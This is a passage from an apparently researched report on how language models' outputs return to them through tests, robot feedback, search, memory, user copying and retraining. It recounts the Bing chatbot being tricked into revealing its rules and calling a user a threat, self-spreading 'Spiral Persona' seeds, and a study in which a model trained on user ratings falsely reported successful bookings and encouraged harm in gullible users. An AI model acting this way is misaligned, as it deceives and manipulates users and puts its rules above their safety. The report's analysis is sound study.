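Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) found a similar result in *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, where they told four models to write more or fewer new test files. The number of repaired bugs changed by at most 13 out of 500, with no significant difference for any model. GPT-5.2 wrote test files for 2.4 percent of the tasks and solved 71.8 percent, while Kimi K2 Thinking wrote them for 97.6 percent and solved 63.4 percent. Models that wrote no test files could still run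 existing tests, so this experiment measures the value of writing tests, not of all feedback.

These effects are small partly because a model's tests can miss the same cases as its repairs. A model that overlooks empty lists, for example, may write a repair and a test that both ignore them, so the test passes. In Lin and colleagues' experiments, 81 to 100 percent of the commercial systems' failed repairs had passed the systems' own checks.

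In *ExecCritic*, Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026) tried to prevent such shared errors by having a separate run write the test without seeing the repair. The repairing model could not change the test and had up to five chances to revise its work after a failure. The percentage of bugs repaired depended on who wrote the tests.

| Source of the test | GPT-5.6, SWE-bench Verified | GPT-5.6, SWE-bench Pro | Qwen-3.5-35B, SWE-bench Verified |
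|---|---|---|---|
| No test supplied | 81.5 | 61.6 | 61.2 |
| Qwen-3.5-35B | – | – | 57.3 |
| GPT-5.6 | 85.7 | 62.3 | 65.3 |
| Official evaluation | 89.7 | 73.4 | 69.4 |

Tests that Qwen wrote made its repairs worse. Only 22.2 percent of them failed on the faulty code and passed on the reference repair, compared with 87.8 percent of GPT-5.6's tests. A bad test can fail on a correct repair, and the model may then replace that repair with a wrong one. After training, 62.2 percent of Qwen's tests met this standard, and using its tests raised the untrained repairing model's result to 64.1 percent.

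Models in the first row could already run their own checks, so the table shows what better feedback adds to ordinary feedback. The tests from the official evaluation added 8 to 12 points, but nobody would have them in normal use, because they help decide whether a repair counts as correct. Some of the gain may come from having up to five more tries, with a check on each, rather than from the information in the output. The experiment on translation into formal logic separated these effects and found that specific corrections helped more than extra tries alone.

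Feedback can also help a weaker model match a stronger one. In *ConvCodeWorld* (2025), some open models that received full test results over several turns matched or exceeded GPT-4's single-attempt score.

For repairs of this kind, an assessor can start by assuming that a strong model gains about one point from running its own checks, and perhaps four from good tests supplied by a separate source. The gain should be larger where the facts that matter can't be learned from the code alone, such as the temperature scale in the tenant's log.

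### Plans for robots

Feedback seems to matter more when software moves physical objects. Some early language-model systems used feedback and others did not. HuggingGPT, which *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) classes as open-loop, planned all its steps in advance from the user's request. ReAct alternated between reasoning and acting, and Inner Monologue added reports of successes, failures and changes in the scene to a robot planner's prompt.

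In *VLCP* (Naouali, Wu and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.5 wrote control programs for a robot arm in a simulator. In the open-loop version, the model wrote one program for the whole task. In the closed-loop version, it saw new images and measurements every 50 steps and rewrote the program, about ten times in all. The open-loop version completed 2 of 57 tasks (3.5 percent), and the closed-loop version completed 20 (35.1 percent).

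The single program also received fresh measurements of the arm at every step and could react to them in any way the model had foreseen. But if it closed the gripper a centimetre too soon, that error stayed in its logic for the rest of the task. When the model could rewrite the program, it recovered from 27.3 percent of failed grasps.

The overall difference is clear, although each version tried each task only once. Naouali and colleagues report that the confidence intervals do not overlap in any of the three groups of scenes, but when recalculated from the success rates, they overlap in two of the three. The closed-loop version also had about ten chances to write a program instead of one. Comparing it with a version that rewrote its program equally often without new observations would show how much the observations contributed.

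In *Using Language Models as Closed-Loop High-Level Planners for Robotics Applications*, Wang, Karnik and colleagues (2025) gave three older models a less detailed job. The models listed which objects to pick up and where to put them, and separate software moved the arm. Revising the plan when an action failed got the objects to the right places more often in all 12 combinations of model and task. The average improvement was 21.7 percent, and seven of the 12 improvements were statistically significant. Nothing else in the scenes moved, so the revisions mainly corrected mistakes in the original plan.

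The same revisions did not clearly improve how well the planner followed rules about the order of the moves. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the planner having only one chance to revise. The type of feedback may matter too, since moving an apple before a lemon can break a rule without causing any action to fail. More frequent revision did not clearly help, because each new plan was a chance to make new mistakes. Planners did better in 21 of 24 comparisons when they were shown their previous plan and which actions had succeeded. Without this information, some failed almost completely.

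The contrast with coding arises partly because a model can read a program's files in advance but can't read how an object will slip in a gripper. It also depends on how easily the system can undo mistakes. *Multi-Turn Code Generation Through Single-Step Rewards* (Jain, Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues, 2025) treats code generation as a problem in which the model can get from any faulty draft to a correct program in one turn. That kind of recovery isn't available to a robot that has pushed a cup off the table or a program that has already sent the landlord an email.

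### How rare the plain completion has become

Current assistants routinely offer features that can return output to the model. OpenAI's *ChatGPT capabilities overview* lists web search, running code to analyse data, memory and scheduled tasks, though which of these are available depends on the user's plan and settings. Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude* describes tools for searching the web, fetching pages, running code and entering commands on a computer. Feedback is nearly universal in coding systems. Every combination of system and model in Lin and colleagues' public records ran code.

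Models still produce plain completions, as when a user asks ChatGPT for a poem that needs no tools or a developer sends a request without offering any. Even a system with tools can act without feedback for a while, because OpenAI lets newer models write several calls in one turn, before they receive any results.

The number of requests does not reliably show whether there was a feedback loop. Some of Anthropic's tools, including the one that runs code, operate on the company's computers and can return their results to the model before it finishes responding. A developer may therefore send one request and receive one answer, even though the model ran a program and read its output along the way.

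## How to trace effects that return through retrieval and memory

The effects of a text can reach the generator long after the session that produced it has ended. Suppose the tenants' association posts the generator's appeal for the heating law on its website. Readers argue about it on a forum, and a local newspaper reports that the council has received 400 letters. A search engine indexes these pages. A month later, the association asks the generator for a second appeal. The chat system searches the web for the heating law and adds the newspaper's report to the context, so the model now reads about an effect of its first appeal.

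Several things have to go right along the way. Somebody has to publish the text, and somebody has to write about its effect. A search engine has to index that page, a later session has to run a search that matches it, and the search system has to rank it high enough for the model to read it. If $q_1, \dots, q_5$ are the probabilities of these steps, each given that the earlier ones have happened, then

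$$P(\text{return}) = q_1\,q_2\,q_3\,q_4\,q_5.$$

If each step has a 50 percent chance of happening, the chance of completing them all is about 3 percent. The tenant's private letter fails at the first step, but a remark by a famous chatbot may pass nearly all of them.

The search might also return the appeal itself. Its words are not feedback by the first section's test, because they would be the same if nobody had written to the council. But its appearance in the results can carry a little information about how readers responded. If the association posted ten appeals and readers copied one onto 50 other sites, the model is more likely to find that one. The model's next appeal may then resemble the text that readers liked, even though no page reports that they liked it.

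The later run may not be able to identify the appeal as the same generator's output. A model with fixed weights doesn't store what it has written since training, so it has to rely on a name on the page, a record in its context or the style of the writing. Names are the easiest clue, because developers usually tell a chat model which product it is part of, and pages about the product use that name. But one name covers every version of the product and every user's session, and anyone can attach it to an invented quotation.

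*Why Simulator AIs want to be Active Inference AIs*, a post based mainly on Jan Kulveit's ideas, lists internet access among the ways to close a language model's feedback loop, and describes the loop as closing outside the model. So whether a search tool provides feedback depends partly on what people publish.

### Bing and the leaked rules

In February 2023 Microsoft began letting people on a waiting list use a chatbot in its Bing search engine. Marvin von Hagen, a student in Munich, got the chatbot to print its confidential instructions, which included its codename, Sydney, by claiming to be a developer at OpenAI. He posted the instructions on Twitter and later asked the chatbot what it knew about him, what it thought of him, and whether protecting its rules mattered more than not harming him.

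*Bing* (Willison, 2023) reproduces the exchange, including the search steps that the system displayed. The chatbot searched for von Hagen's name and for "Bing Chat". In its reply, it mentioned his tweet about the rules, described him as a potential threat and put the rules ahead of not harming him. The whole route is traceable here. The chatbot produced a text, a reader published it, and a search brought news of the publication into a later answer. This took about a week at most, since Microsoft had announced the chatbot only the week before. The shared name made attribution easy, and the chatbot referred to the leaked rules as "my document".

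The threatening tone is poor evidence that the system was pursuing a goal. Von Hagen's question had contrasted the chatbot's rules with his safety, and the reply continued in the same terms. Ben Thompson, who writes the newsletter Stratechery, asked the chatbot what it knew about von Hagen. The answer mentioned the same tweet, but the chatbot answered no when Thompson asked whether the tweet bothered it. It also wrote that if von Hagen harmed it, it would report this to its developers and not retaliate. A system that was steadily trying to protect its rules should have treated news of a leak more consistently. However, two conversations are too few to show how much of the difference came from the wording of the questions, from random sampling or from changes that Microsoft made in between.

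Over about two hours, Thompson drew out an emotional character called Sydney, but he also noticed that after a search the chatbot was much more likely to go back to being a plain search assistant. He thought the latest answer had the most influence on the next one. If so, the search results that brought in outside news also tended to displace the character that might have acted on it.

Another case from that month is harder to trace. NBC DFW's *Bing's AI Chatbot Has Insulted People's Looks and Compared Them to Hitler*, a report from the Associated Press, describes a long conversation in which the chatbot complained about news coverage of its mistakes and accused the reporter of lying. The report does not establish whether the chatbot found that coverage through search or the reporter described it. Asked for comment the next day, the chatbot answered that it didn't recall talking to the Associated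 Press. A complaint about press coverage doesn't prove that any coverage reached the chatbot through search unless there is a record of the searches, like the one in von Hagen's exchange.

A chatbot's text can also reach a different company's chatbot. In March 2023, Bing's chatbot answered that Google had shut down its rival chatbot, Bard. Willison (2023) traced the claim to a joke on the forum Hacker News. Bard had cited the joke when it said it had already been shut down, a tweet showed Bard's answer, and Bing cited a news article about the tweet. Neither chatbot could recognise where the claim started.

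### Grok's surname

On July 8, 2025, Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, posted antisemitic comments on the social network X, according to PolitiFact. It had also called itself "MechaHitler", which became a popular meme. By July 13, users were reporting that Grok 4 Heavy, an expensive version of the chatbot, gave its surname as "Hitler", according to TechIssuesToday. Two days later, xAI explained in a statement quoted by Willison (2025) that the model has no surname, so it had searched the internet for one and found the meme.

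Only xAI has given this explanation, but it fits the dates and the reports that different users got the same answer. The loop took about five days and mainly returned the earlier text, which people had repeated because it shocked them. Engineers would call Grok's loop positive feedback because it reinforced the original signal, whereas negative feedback, such as a thermostat's, reduces the distance from a target. If newspapers report the surname, the next search finds more pages that connect it with Grok.

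Nothing in xAI's account suggests that Grok wrote the July 8 posts so that a later run would find them, or that the later run was trying to do anything but answer the question. The later run searched because it lacked a fact, and the results reflected what people had been writing about. The case shows that a character's invented name can outlast the session that produced it, even without a memory feature or a change to the weights.

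In the same statement, xAI described a second problem that could affect many more questions. When a user asked Grok 4 for its opinion, the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions, then searched for what xAI or Musk had said so that it could agree with the company. Willison (2025) thought the model was also looking for opinions Grok had already expressed, and that xAI probably hadn't intended this. Grok could then base later answers on ones it had already published. xAI added instructions telling Grok to base its answers on its own analysis, not on the stated beliefs of "past Grok", and to avoid searching the web for its own identity or preferences. Grok kept its search tool, so the fix depends on the model following those instructions.

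### Do search systems favour machine-written text?

Both Bing and Grok were in the news. For an ordinary text, much depends on how a search system ranks machine-written pages against human ones. Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*, tested 13 neural retrievers, which are networks that score how well a passage matches a query. They used 14 collections that pair human-written passages with machine-written versions intended to have the same meaning. Their measure compares the sources of the top five results:

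$$\Delta = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{5} w_i s_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{5} w_i}, \qquad w_i = \frac{1}{\log_2(1+i)},$$

where $s_i$ is $+1$ if the result in place $i$ is human-written and $-1$ if it is machine-written. The weights make higher places count for more. A value of $-0.1$ means that machine-written passages have 55 percent of the weighted places.

Five of the retrievers were trained mainly on relevance labels, which mark the passages that answer each query. They favoured machine-written text in all 70 combinations of retriever and collection, and the preference was statistically significant in 61. The machine-written share ranged from just over 50 to 67 percent. The other eight retrievers gave mixed results, and some strongly favoured human text.

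To test whether the labels caused the preference, Huang and colleagues trained three of the other retrievers on them. One of these, SimCSE, favoured human text in 13 of the 14 collections before this training and machine-written text in 13 of 14 afterwards. This is probably because passages labelled relevant tend to be more fluent, meaning that a language model can predict their words more easily. Machine-written passages are also more fluent, so a retriever that learns to reward fluency favours them too. However, fluency correlated only weakly with the retrievers' scores, so it can't be the whole explanation. Older search methods that match words instead of learned representations don't consistently prefer either source, according to *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?* (2025).

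A modest preference can have a large effect when machine-written pages are numerous or designed to rank well. In *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, Yu, Kim and Kim (2026) used Google to collect ten web pages for each of 1,000 questions. They then added machine-written articles one at a time, up to 20 per question, and had a language model answer from the top ten results. One version of the experiment ranked pages with BM25, a standard word-matching formula, and the other ranked them with a language model.

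| Machine-written share of all pages | Share of top ten (BM25) | Share of top ten (language model) | Correct answers (BM25 / language model) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 68% / 68% |
| 33% | 43% | 45% | 69% / 70% |
| 50% | 68% | 76% | 69% / 71% |
| 67% | 81% | 80% | 68% / 70% |

After ten articles were added to the ten original pages, the added articles filled about seven of the top ten places. Accuracy hardly changed, so a company that monitored only the quality of its answers would not have noticed the shift.

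These articles had advantages that the association's appeal would lack. Yu and colleagues had a model combine several of the original pages into each article and include their distinctive keywords. The articles contained the correct answer 67 percent of the time, compared with 52 percent for the original pages. They may therefore have ranked highly because they were good summaries. When Yu and colleagues instead added deliberately misleading articles, these took only 19 percent of the top places under BM25 and almost none with the language model, even when they made up two thirds of all pages.

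### When a model reads its own articles

Once a model's text reaches the context, it can have more influence than its share of the pages suggests. In *RAG Collapse*, Druck and Smith (2026) simulated this with 1,019 questions and models from three companies. RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means answering from documents that a search has found. In each round, a model answered a question ten times from a set of web pages. The model then expanded some of the answers into articles, which the researchers put among the pages for the next round. *Spiral of Silence* (2024) had used a similar loop and hypothesised that it would gradually push human-written texts down the rankings.

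In 79.6 percent of the 1,528 simulations, the model ended up giving essentially the same answer every time. When it was asked for the best streamers on the video site Twitch, some names at first appeared in all ten answers and others in only two. After five rounds, each of which replaced one original page with an article, every name appeared either in all the answers or in none. The answers did not converge like this when the researchers added no articles.

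Random copying explains part of the result. In a simplified version, each round picks one answer at random and bases all the next answers on it. If a share $p_t$ of the answers in round $t$ mention a streamer, then

$$E[p_{t+1} \mid p_t] = p_t.$$

A streamer's average share of the answers across runs doesn't change, but in a single run it ends at 0 or 1. A streamer who starts in 20 percent of the answers has a 20 percent chance of ending in all of them and an 80 percent chance of disappearing. The winners in the real simulations also seem to have been random, because nine runs of the Twitch question ended with different sets of names. A loop like this makes answers more uniform without moving them towards any particular goal.

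Random copying alone would not give one article among several pages such a large effect. Druck and Smith found that the models cited their own articles disproportionately, even compared with other machine-written pages and after accounting for quality. The pages were labelled with numbers instead of web addresses, so the model was not told which one it had written. Druck and Smith suggest that a model is more likely to cite a page that gives its own answer in its own style. It could do so without identifying the author.

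The number of rounds is a poor guide to how fast this would happen on the real web. Two of the three types of simulation guaranteed that the model would read its own articles. In the third, the articles had to compete with the original pages in a search, but nobody added new human writing, as people do on the web every day. The results still matter for narrow questions that few pages cover. If the association's appeal is one of only five pages about a local heating law, the generator may rely heavily on its own arguments when it writes the next appeal, whether or not they persuaded anybody.

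### What memory brings into a later session

Memory is a shorter route, because nothing has to be published or indexed. In April 2025 OpenAI let ChatGPT draw on a user's past chats, and Anthropic and Google added similar features to Claude and Gemini later that year. These products have used two methods. One is to keep short notes, such as "rents a flat with faulty heating", and insert them when a new session begins. The other is to summarise or search old conversations and insert the parts that seem relevant. The model's weights stay the same, and users can switch the features off.

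A chatbot's statements about its memory are unreliable. Willison records that in February 2023 a user asked Bing's chatbot whether it could remember their previous conversation. It answered that it stored all its conversations, offered to recall the last one and then produced an empty box. The system kept nothing between sessions. An assessor should therefore check what the software places in the context rather than rely on the model's answers.

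Suppose the tenant took the generator's advice in March and sent the landlord a polite letter. When the tenant returns in May, the note about faulty heating helps the model answer, but neither the note nor the old conversation shows whether the letter worked. For the result to reach the model, the tenant must report it, the software must save the report, and the May session must retrieve it. If the tenant reports one result in five, and saving and retrieval each work half the time, 5 percent of the results reach the model.

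The reports that do return may be misleading. Suppose 70 of 100 pieces of advice work, and the tenant mentions one success in ten but half of the failures. The saved conversations will contain 7 successes and 15 failures, and a model that takes them at face value will conclude that the advice works about a third of the time. A tenant who mostly shares good news would make the advice look better than it is. Each user's memory is also normally separate, so the model can't correct the error by looking at what happened to other tenants.

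Models usually made better hospital predictions in *LLM-as-RNN*, and better robot plans in tests by Wang and colleagues, when given a record of actual results, which a saved chat often lacks.

Memory can change how a model treats a user without giving it any information about results. If a note records that the tenant dislikes formal language, the next letter will be less formal, even if formal letters work better on this landlord. Stored chats also consist largely of the model's own words. If they influence a model as its own articles did in the experiments by Druck and Smith, it may keep repeating its first suggestion. Those experiments did not involve a user's history, so this is still a conjecture.

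Outside experiments, it is hard to separate the effect of memory from everything else that changes in a product. In 2025 some ChatGPT users credited the new memory feature with helping a mystical character to emerge in their chats. Adele Lopez (2025) collected such accounts in *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, but noted that the cases became common at the start of April, before OpenAI announced the feature on April 10. Lopez suspected a March 27 update to the model instead. To isolate the effect of memory, a researcher can give the same model the same request with and without the saved material, repeating this often enough to allow for random variation.

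### People who carry text between sessions

A person can connect two sessions that share no software. The tenant might copy the generator's letter and the landlord's answer into a new chat, perhaps with another company's model. That model then has both the letter and the answer, which is usually better feedback than a web search would provide. People do this for ordinary reasons, such as reaching a chat's length limit or wanting a second opinion.

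The AI characters that Lopez studied made unusual use of such copying. Lopez manually reviewed hundreds, possibly thousands, of Reddit accounts whose owners had begun posting on behalf of an AI character, usually one that had first appeared in ChatGPT with GPT-4o. The characters claimed to be conscious, and Lopez called them Spiral Personas because they kept returning to the theme of spirals. According to Lopez, they persuaded their users to do things that helped such characters spread.

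The accounts shared short prompts called "seeds," which were meant to bring up a similar character in somebody else's chat. They also shared longer files called "spores," which describe one particular character so that a user can continue it in a new session or on another model. Lopez tried a few seeds on ChatGPT 5 and found that they worked about half the time. Users also set up forums where two characters exchanged messages, and people copied each reply across. Some wrote manifestos meant to enter the training data of future models.

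One commenter on the post described pasting whole transcripts from one model into another, then asking the AI to compress its character into a short text to save context. Starting a chat with this text reportedly brought back the same character on GPT-4o, Gemini, Grok, Claude and Kimi, but models that reason at length before answering tended to drop it. Nobody checked this comparison between models, and the commenter also reported spending months in an altered mental state during this period.

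Such texts can spread even if no run of the model ever learns what became of them. Suppose each user who posts a seed reaches $n$ readers, a share $u$ of them try it, and a share $s$ of those attempts produce a character whose user posts the seed in turn. The average number of new posters per poster is

$$R = n\,u\,s.$$

With 200 readers, a 1 percent chance that each tries the seed, and a success rate of one half, $R$ is 1. If $R$ is lower, the seed dies out, and if it is higher, the seed spreads until it runs out of willing readers. If users post several versions, the ones that people copy most become the most common. The users are then selecting among versions, as the checker did when picking a working program from 20 blind attempts. This selection can favour texts that are good at getting copied, even if the generator that wrote them had no such aim and no feedback.

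### How strong is the evidence from Lopez?

Lopez considered several explanations and thought it most likely that these characters spread without much deliberate planning. This remains uncertain, partly because the post contains few full conversations. Readers can't tell from a Reddit post calling for AI rights whether the model or the user first proposed writing it. Lopez also looked for accounts that fitted the pattern, so the collection can't show how common it is among ChatGPT's users. CivAI's *Parasitic AI* presents a version of what Lopez described and is not independent confirmation.

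The first long reply to the post questioned the comparison with parasites. If people believe that a conscious being in distress has asked them for help, they will naturally spread its messages, even if the belief is mistaken. The commenter said Lopez's approach was like describing Christianity as a kind of text that infects its readers, without mentioning that Christians believe its claims. Another commenter replied that studying how texts spread can be useful without going into anyone's beliefs. But as the first commenter argued, predicting which texts will spread requires explaining why people choose to pass them on. *Persona Parasitology*, a later post, called the discussion mostly descriptive and raised the question of what the comparison with parasites would predict.

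It is also unclear how much information the copied text carries. One commenter suggested that the models might already tend to produce such a character, so that a seed only triggers it. Lopez's observations partly support this. GPT-4o seems to have produced these characters without a seed, and the main themes apparently arose separately in many chats, which annoyed users who thought somebody had stolen their ideas. Two characters may therefore be similar more because they come from the same model than because anything passed between them.

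Researchers could test this fairly simply by giving a model several seeds with different invented details, such as a name or a promise to a particular person, and counting how many of the details appear in the seeds the new character writes. If the details survive several generations of copying, the text carries information from one session to the next. If only the spirals survive, the model is probably supplying them.

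### How the routes compare

The routes differ in delay, information and attribution.

| Route | Typical delay | What can return | Connection to the earlier output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search finds the text | Days or longer | The words, and a hint of their popularity | A name or familiar style, if anything |
| Search finds news of an effect | Days or longer | Somebody's report of what happened | Good only if the report identifies the text |
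| Stored notes | Until the next session | A few facts, rarely a result | Usually none |
| Past conversations | Until the next session | The advice and anything the user reported | Good if the user reported the result there |
| A person pastes text | Whenever the person chooses | Whatever the person has kept | As good as the person's account |

For most private uses, the user is the best source of feedback. A tenant who pastes in the landlord's answer gives the model more relevant information than a search or a note about the heating would. For a text with a large audience, a search can find effects that no single user knows about, such as the 400 letters to the council. But it will find the striking ones first. The press covered the Bing chatbot's threats, while Microsoft's claim that most users had responded positively got only one sentence. A model that judged its earlier work by such coverage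 would get a distorted picture.

Even when the later run can identify its own text, the text's effect may be unclear, since an inspector's visit could also have persuaded the landlord to repair the boiler. A saved conversation that contains the advice and then news of the repair makes the connection look stronger than it is. Determining what the text caused usually takes a comparison, for example between towns that received the appeal and towns that did not. These routes can supply one only if somebody has made it and written it down.

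Switching off search and memory removes four of the five routes in the table. The fifth remains because a user can still copy generated text and paste it into a message. The system's settings don't show this, but an assessor can detect it by looking in users' messages for long passages that the generator, or another one, appears to have written.

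## How training on past outputs and user reactions closes a slower loop

Training changes a generator's weights, which affects every later session, whereas search, memory and pasted text change only what it reads in particular sessions. Suppose thousands of tenants ask for letters to their landlords, and some rate the letters or report how their landlords responded. If the developer trains the next version of the model on those conversations, past landlords' reactions can influence the letter a new tenant gets, even with search and memory switched off.

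### Outputs as actions

Active inference is a theory from neuroscience in which perception and action both reduce the difference between what a creature predicts it will sense and what it actually senses. Someone who expects to be warm but feels cold can either revise the expectation or put on a jumper.

Kulveit and colleagues apply this theory to language models. Training corresponds to perception, because it adjusts the weights until the model predicts its input text better. The model's outputs correspond to actions, and some of their consequences end up in text that later models train on. Other researchers had argued that language models differ from living things in being passive, but Kulveit and colleagues consider this a difference of degree. What a language model lacks, on their account, is a fast way to perceive the results of its actions. They describe three ways in which training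 could supply one, starting with the loosest loop:

- Published outputs: people post generated text online, developers don't filter it out, and the next model trains on it.
- Conversations: developers use people's chats with a model to fine-tune (further train) later versions of it.
- Continuous learning: the model's outputs and users' responses update the weights directly while the model is in use.

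Web search can return effects sooner than any of these usually do, but it leaves the weights alone.

Kulveit and colleagues expect tighter loops to teach models more about themselves. They compare a model to a person who sees only the pictures from dozens of security cameras. The person could try to find themselves by looking for someone with the right hair colour, but waving a hand and looking for the figure that waves would work better.

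They also expect models to make the world more like their own predictions. *Why Simulator AIs want to be Active Inference AIs* gives the example of a model that finds a very good way to explain a formula. Many people learn the explanation in chats and repeat it in papers and blogs. The next model trains on those pages, and if it has or discovers the same way of computing the explanation, training reinforces that computation. This counts as feedback because the number of copies depends on how readers responded. The post labels its predictions speculative, and neither work measures how strong the effect is.

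### Which routes exist in 2026

People have posted chatbot answers online for years, so developers who train on recent web pages will include some of them unless their filters catch every one. Outsiders can rarely tell how many remain, because developers publish little about their training data.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes five major updates to GPT-4o in about its first year in ChatGPT. All five involved further training, and at least one used users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. This loop can therefore run several times a year, faster than the yearly cycle that Kulveit and colleagues estimated for new generations of models.

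Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, has come closest to continuous learning in a widely used product. In March 2026, according to Daily Dose of DS, it described a system that turns users' interactions with its coding model, Composer, into rewards for training. Cursor collects billions of tokens from these interactions in each cycle and can release new weights every five hours. With an earlier model, which suggests edits as a programmer types, Cursor took 1.5 to 2 hours to release a version and collect the data for the next step. The resulting model made 21 percent fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28 percent higher rate. If programmers worked as much as before, the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed, since $0.79 \times 1.28 \approx 1.01$, and the model mainly learned to leave out suggestions that people would have rejected.

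Even this system learns in batches from many users. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains that praising a typical chat model during a conversation does not change its weights. One obstacle to updating the weights this way is catastrophic forgetting, in which training on new material overwrites what a network learned before. *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* argues that AI companies still discard their most valuable data by not learning from deployment.

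### When a prediction changes what it predicts

In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues developed a mathematical theory of models that change the data they later train on. They call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. For example, a bank that expects an applicant to default may charge a high interest rate, which makes default more likely.

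Let $\theta$ stand for the model's parameters and $D(\theta)$ for the distribution of data that arises when people use that model. If $\ell(Z;\theta)$ measures the model's error on a data point $Z$, retraining on the latest data gives

$$\theta_{t+1} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim D(\theta_t)}\,\ell(Z;\theta).$$

Each version of the model is the best fit to the data the previous version helped produce. If retraining returns the same parameters, the model is performatively stable.

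Suppose a chatbot tells people how many days a heating repair usually takes, and landlords who read a higher figure feel less need to hurry. When the chatbot gives the figure $\theta$, the average repair takes $10 + 0.2\theta$ days. With squared error, the best prediction is the average of the latest data, so

$$\theta_{t+1} = 10 + 0.2\,\theta_t.$$

If $\theta$ starts at 0, successive rounds of retraining give 10, 12, 12.4 and 12.48, and the value settles at 12.5 because $10 + 0.2 \times 12.5 = 12.5$. The chatbot is then right on average, but repairs take 2.5 days longer than they would without its influence. Someone who only compared its predictions with actual repair times would not notice the delay.

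Each round cuts the distance to 12.5 to a fifth of what it was. In general, Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges if $\varepsilon < \gamma/\beta$. Here $\varepsilon$ limits how far the data shift for a given change in the parameters, $\beta$ limits how fast the slope of the error function changes, and $\gamma$ is a lower limit on the error function's curvature. For squared error, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are equal, so $\varepsilon$ must be below 1, and in this example it is 0.2. If a higher figure instead made tenants complain sooner, so that the average was $10 - \theta$, the predictions would alternate between 10 and 0 forever.

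The proof does not cover language models, whose error functions lack the required curvature. It also assumes that the data depend only on the current model, but old web pages and habits persist after a model is gone. The survey *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) adds that where retraining settles may depend on where it starts.

A stable model need not have the smallest possible error. In a version of an example by Perdomo and colleagues, a model gives a probability $q$ that a landlord will make a repair within a week, and the true probability is $0.7 + 0.2(q - 0.5)$. Retraining settles at $q = 0.75$, where the prediction matches the true probability. But the squared error is smallest at $q = 0.83$, where only 77 percent of landlords make the repair in time. The exaggerated prediction lowers the error because it makes the outcome less uncertain. According to *Outside the Echo Chamber*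 (2021), the stable point can be arbitrarily worse than the best one.

An advantage of this gap is that retraining can change the world considerably without steering it toward a particular outcome. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) points out that repeated retraining leads to honest predictions, and that where it settles depends on circumstances such as the starting point. Whether a stable point serves some goal does not affect where retraining settles.

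### When training rewards a shift in the inputs

Some kinds of training favour changing the world to make the task easier. For example, if a news site scores its recommender on how well it predicts users' clicks, the recommender can score higher by learning what people like, or by driving away readers whose tastes are hard to predict. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies when a system learns the second strategy. A system has an incentive to change its own inputs whenever doing so would improve its score. The incentive stays hidden if the training method would not teach the system to exploit it, however long training lasted.

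In one test, a model predicts two numbers that are zero on average, so the best prediction for both is zero. But if the model predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other will be exactly zero in the next round. The model could accept a larger error now to make its next task easier. In another test, a player plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers the current reward by half a point and raises the next round's by a full point, but the training method counts only the current reward.

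Ordinary training almost never taught the systems to give up immediate reward for later reward. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which trains several learners side by side and periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. A learner whose earlier sacrifices have made its current task easier does better in that comparison, so the method copies it. With large populations, the systems often failed the tests, even though the measure of success stayed the same.

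Cooperation also persisted without selection between learners. In three of five runs, a single learner using a method called Q-learning kept cooperating about 80 to 90 percent of the time. It tended to repeat its moves, so it often received the reward for its last cooperation while cooperating again, and it credited that reward to the current move instead of the previous one.

Krueger and colleagues tried to remove the incentive by rotating learners among copies of the environment, so that each learner's sacrifice benefited the next learner in that copy. This worked well in the simple tests but poorly in a simulated news site. On the news site, population-based training produced accurate recommenders sooner, but readers' interests also drifted further. When recommenders of equal accuracy were compared, population-based training caused extra drift only at accuracies above 60 percent.

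Developers of chat models also select between versions. Before a release, OpenAI gives a candidate to a small number of users and looks at their ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. A version that made people rely on it more could do well on these measures, even if its training never rewarded reliance. Krueger and colleagues used small networks and artificial environments, so their results give reason to investigate this possibility but don't show that it is likely.

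### Training on users' approval

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model much more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, changed how memory worked and used more recent data. The company believes that these changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. It also believes that the ratings probably amplified the shift, because people sometimes prefer agreeable answers. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, an earlier OpenAI statement, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

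OpenAI's standard tests had looked good, and the users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no test for sycophancy and released the update anyway. It changed the model's instructions late on April 27 and began restoring the previous version the next day. The developers thus observed an effect of the weights and reversed it within days, through a faster feedback loop than the one that had caused the problem.

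This is good evidence that user ratings entered the training of a model with a huge audience. It is weaker evidence of how much they contributed, because OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and several changes happened at once. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) isolated the effect of ratings in an experiment with simulated users, reported in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*.

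The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model already trained to avoid harmful answers. In each round, the model talked to simulated users, and the researchers labelled the conversations good or bad according to the users' reactions and trained the model on those labels. In one setting, the model tried to book a ticket with a tool that always failed, but users could not see the failure. Users disliked hearing about errors, so the model learned to say that the booking had succeeded or to talk them out of the trip. In therapy-like chats, it learned to encourage drug use, violence and theft among users who rewarded encouragement. These behaviours appeared within a few rounds.

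Most people would not reward such advice, so Williams and colleagues also tried a population in which only 2 percent of the simulated users rewarded it. The model learned to recognise these users from the conversation and encouraged harmful behaviour only with them, even when it was not told that they were gullible. Standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity did not reveal the change.

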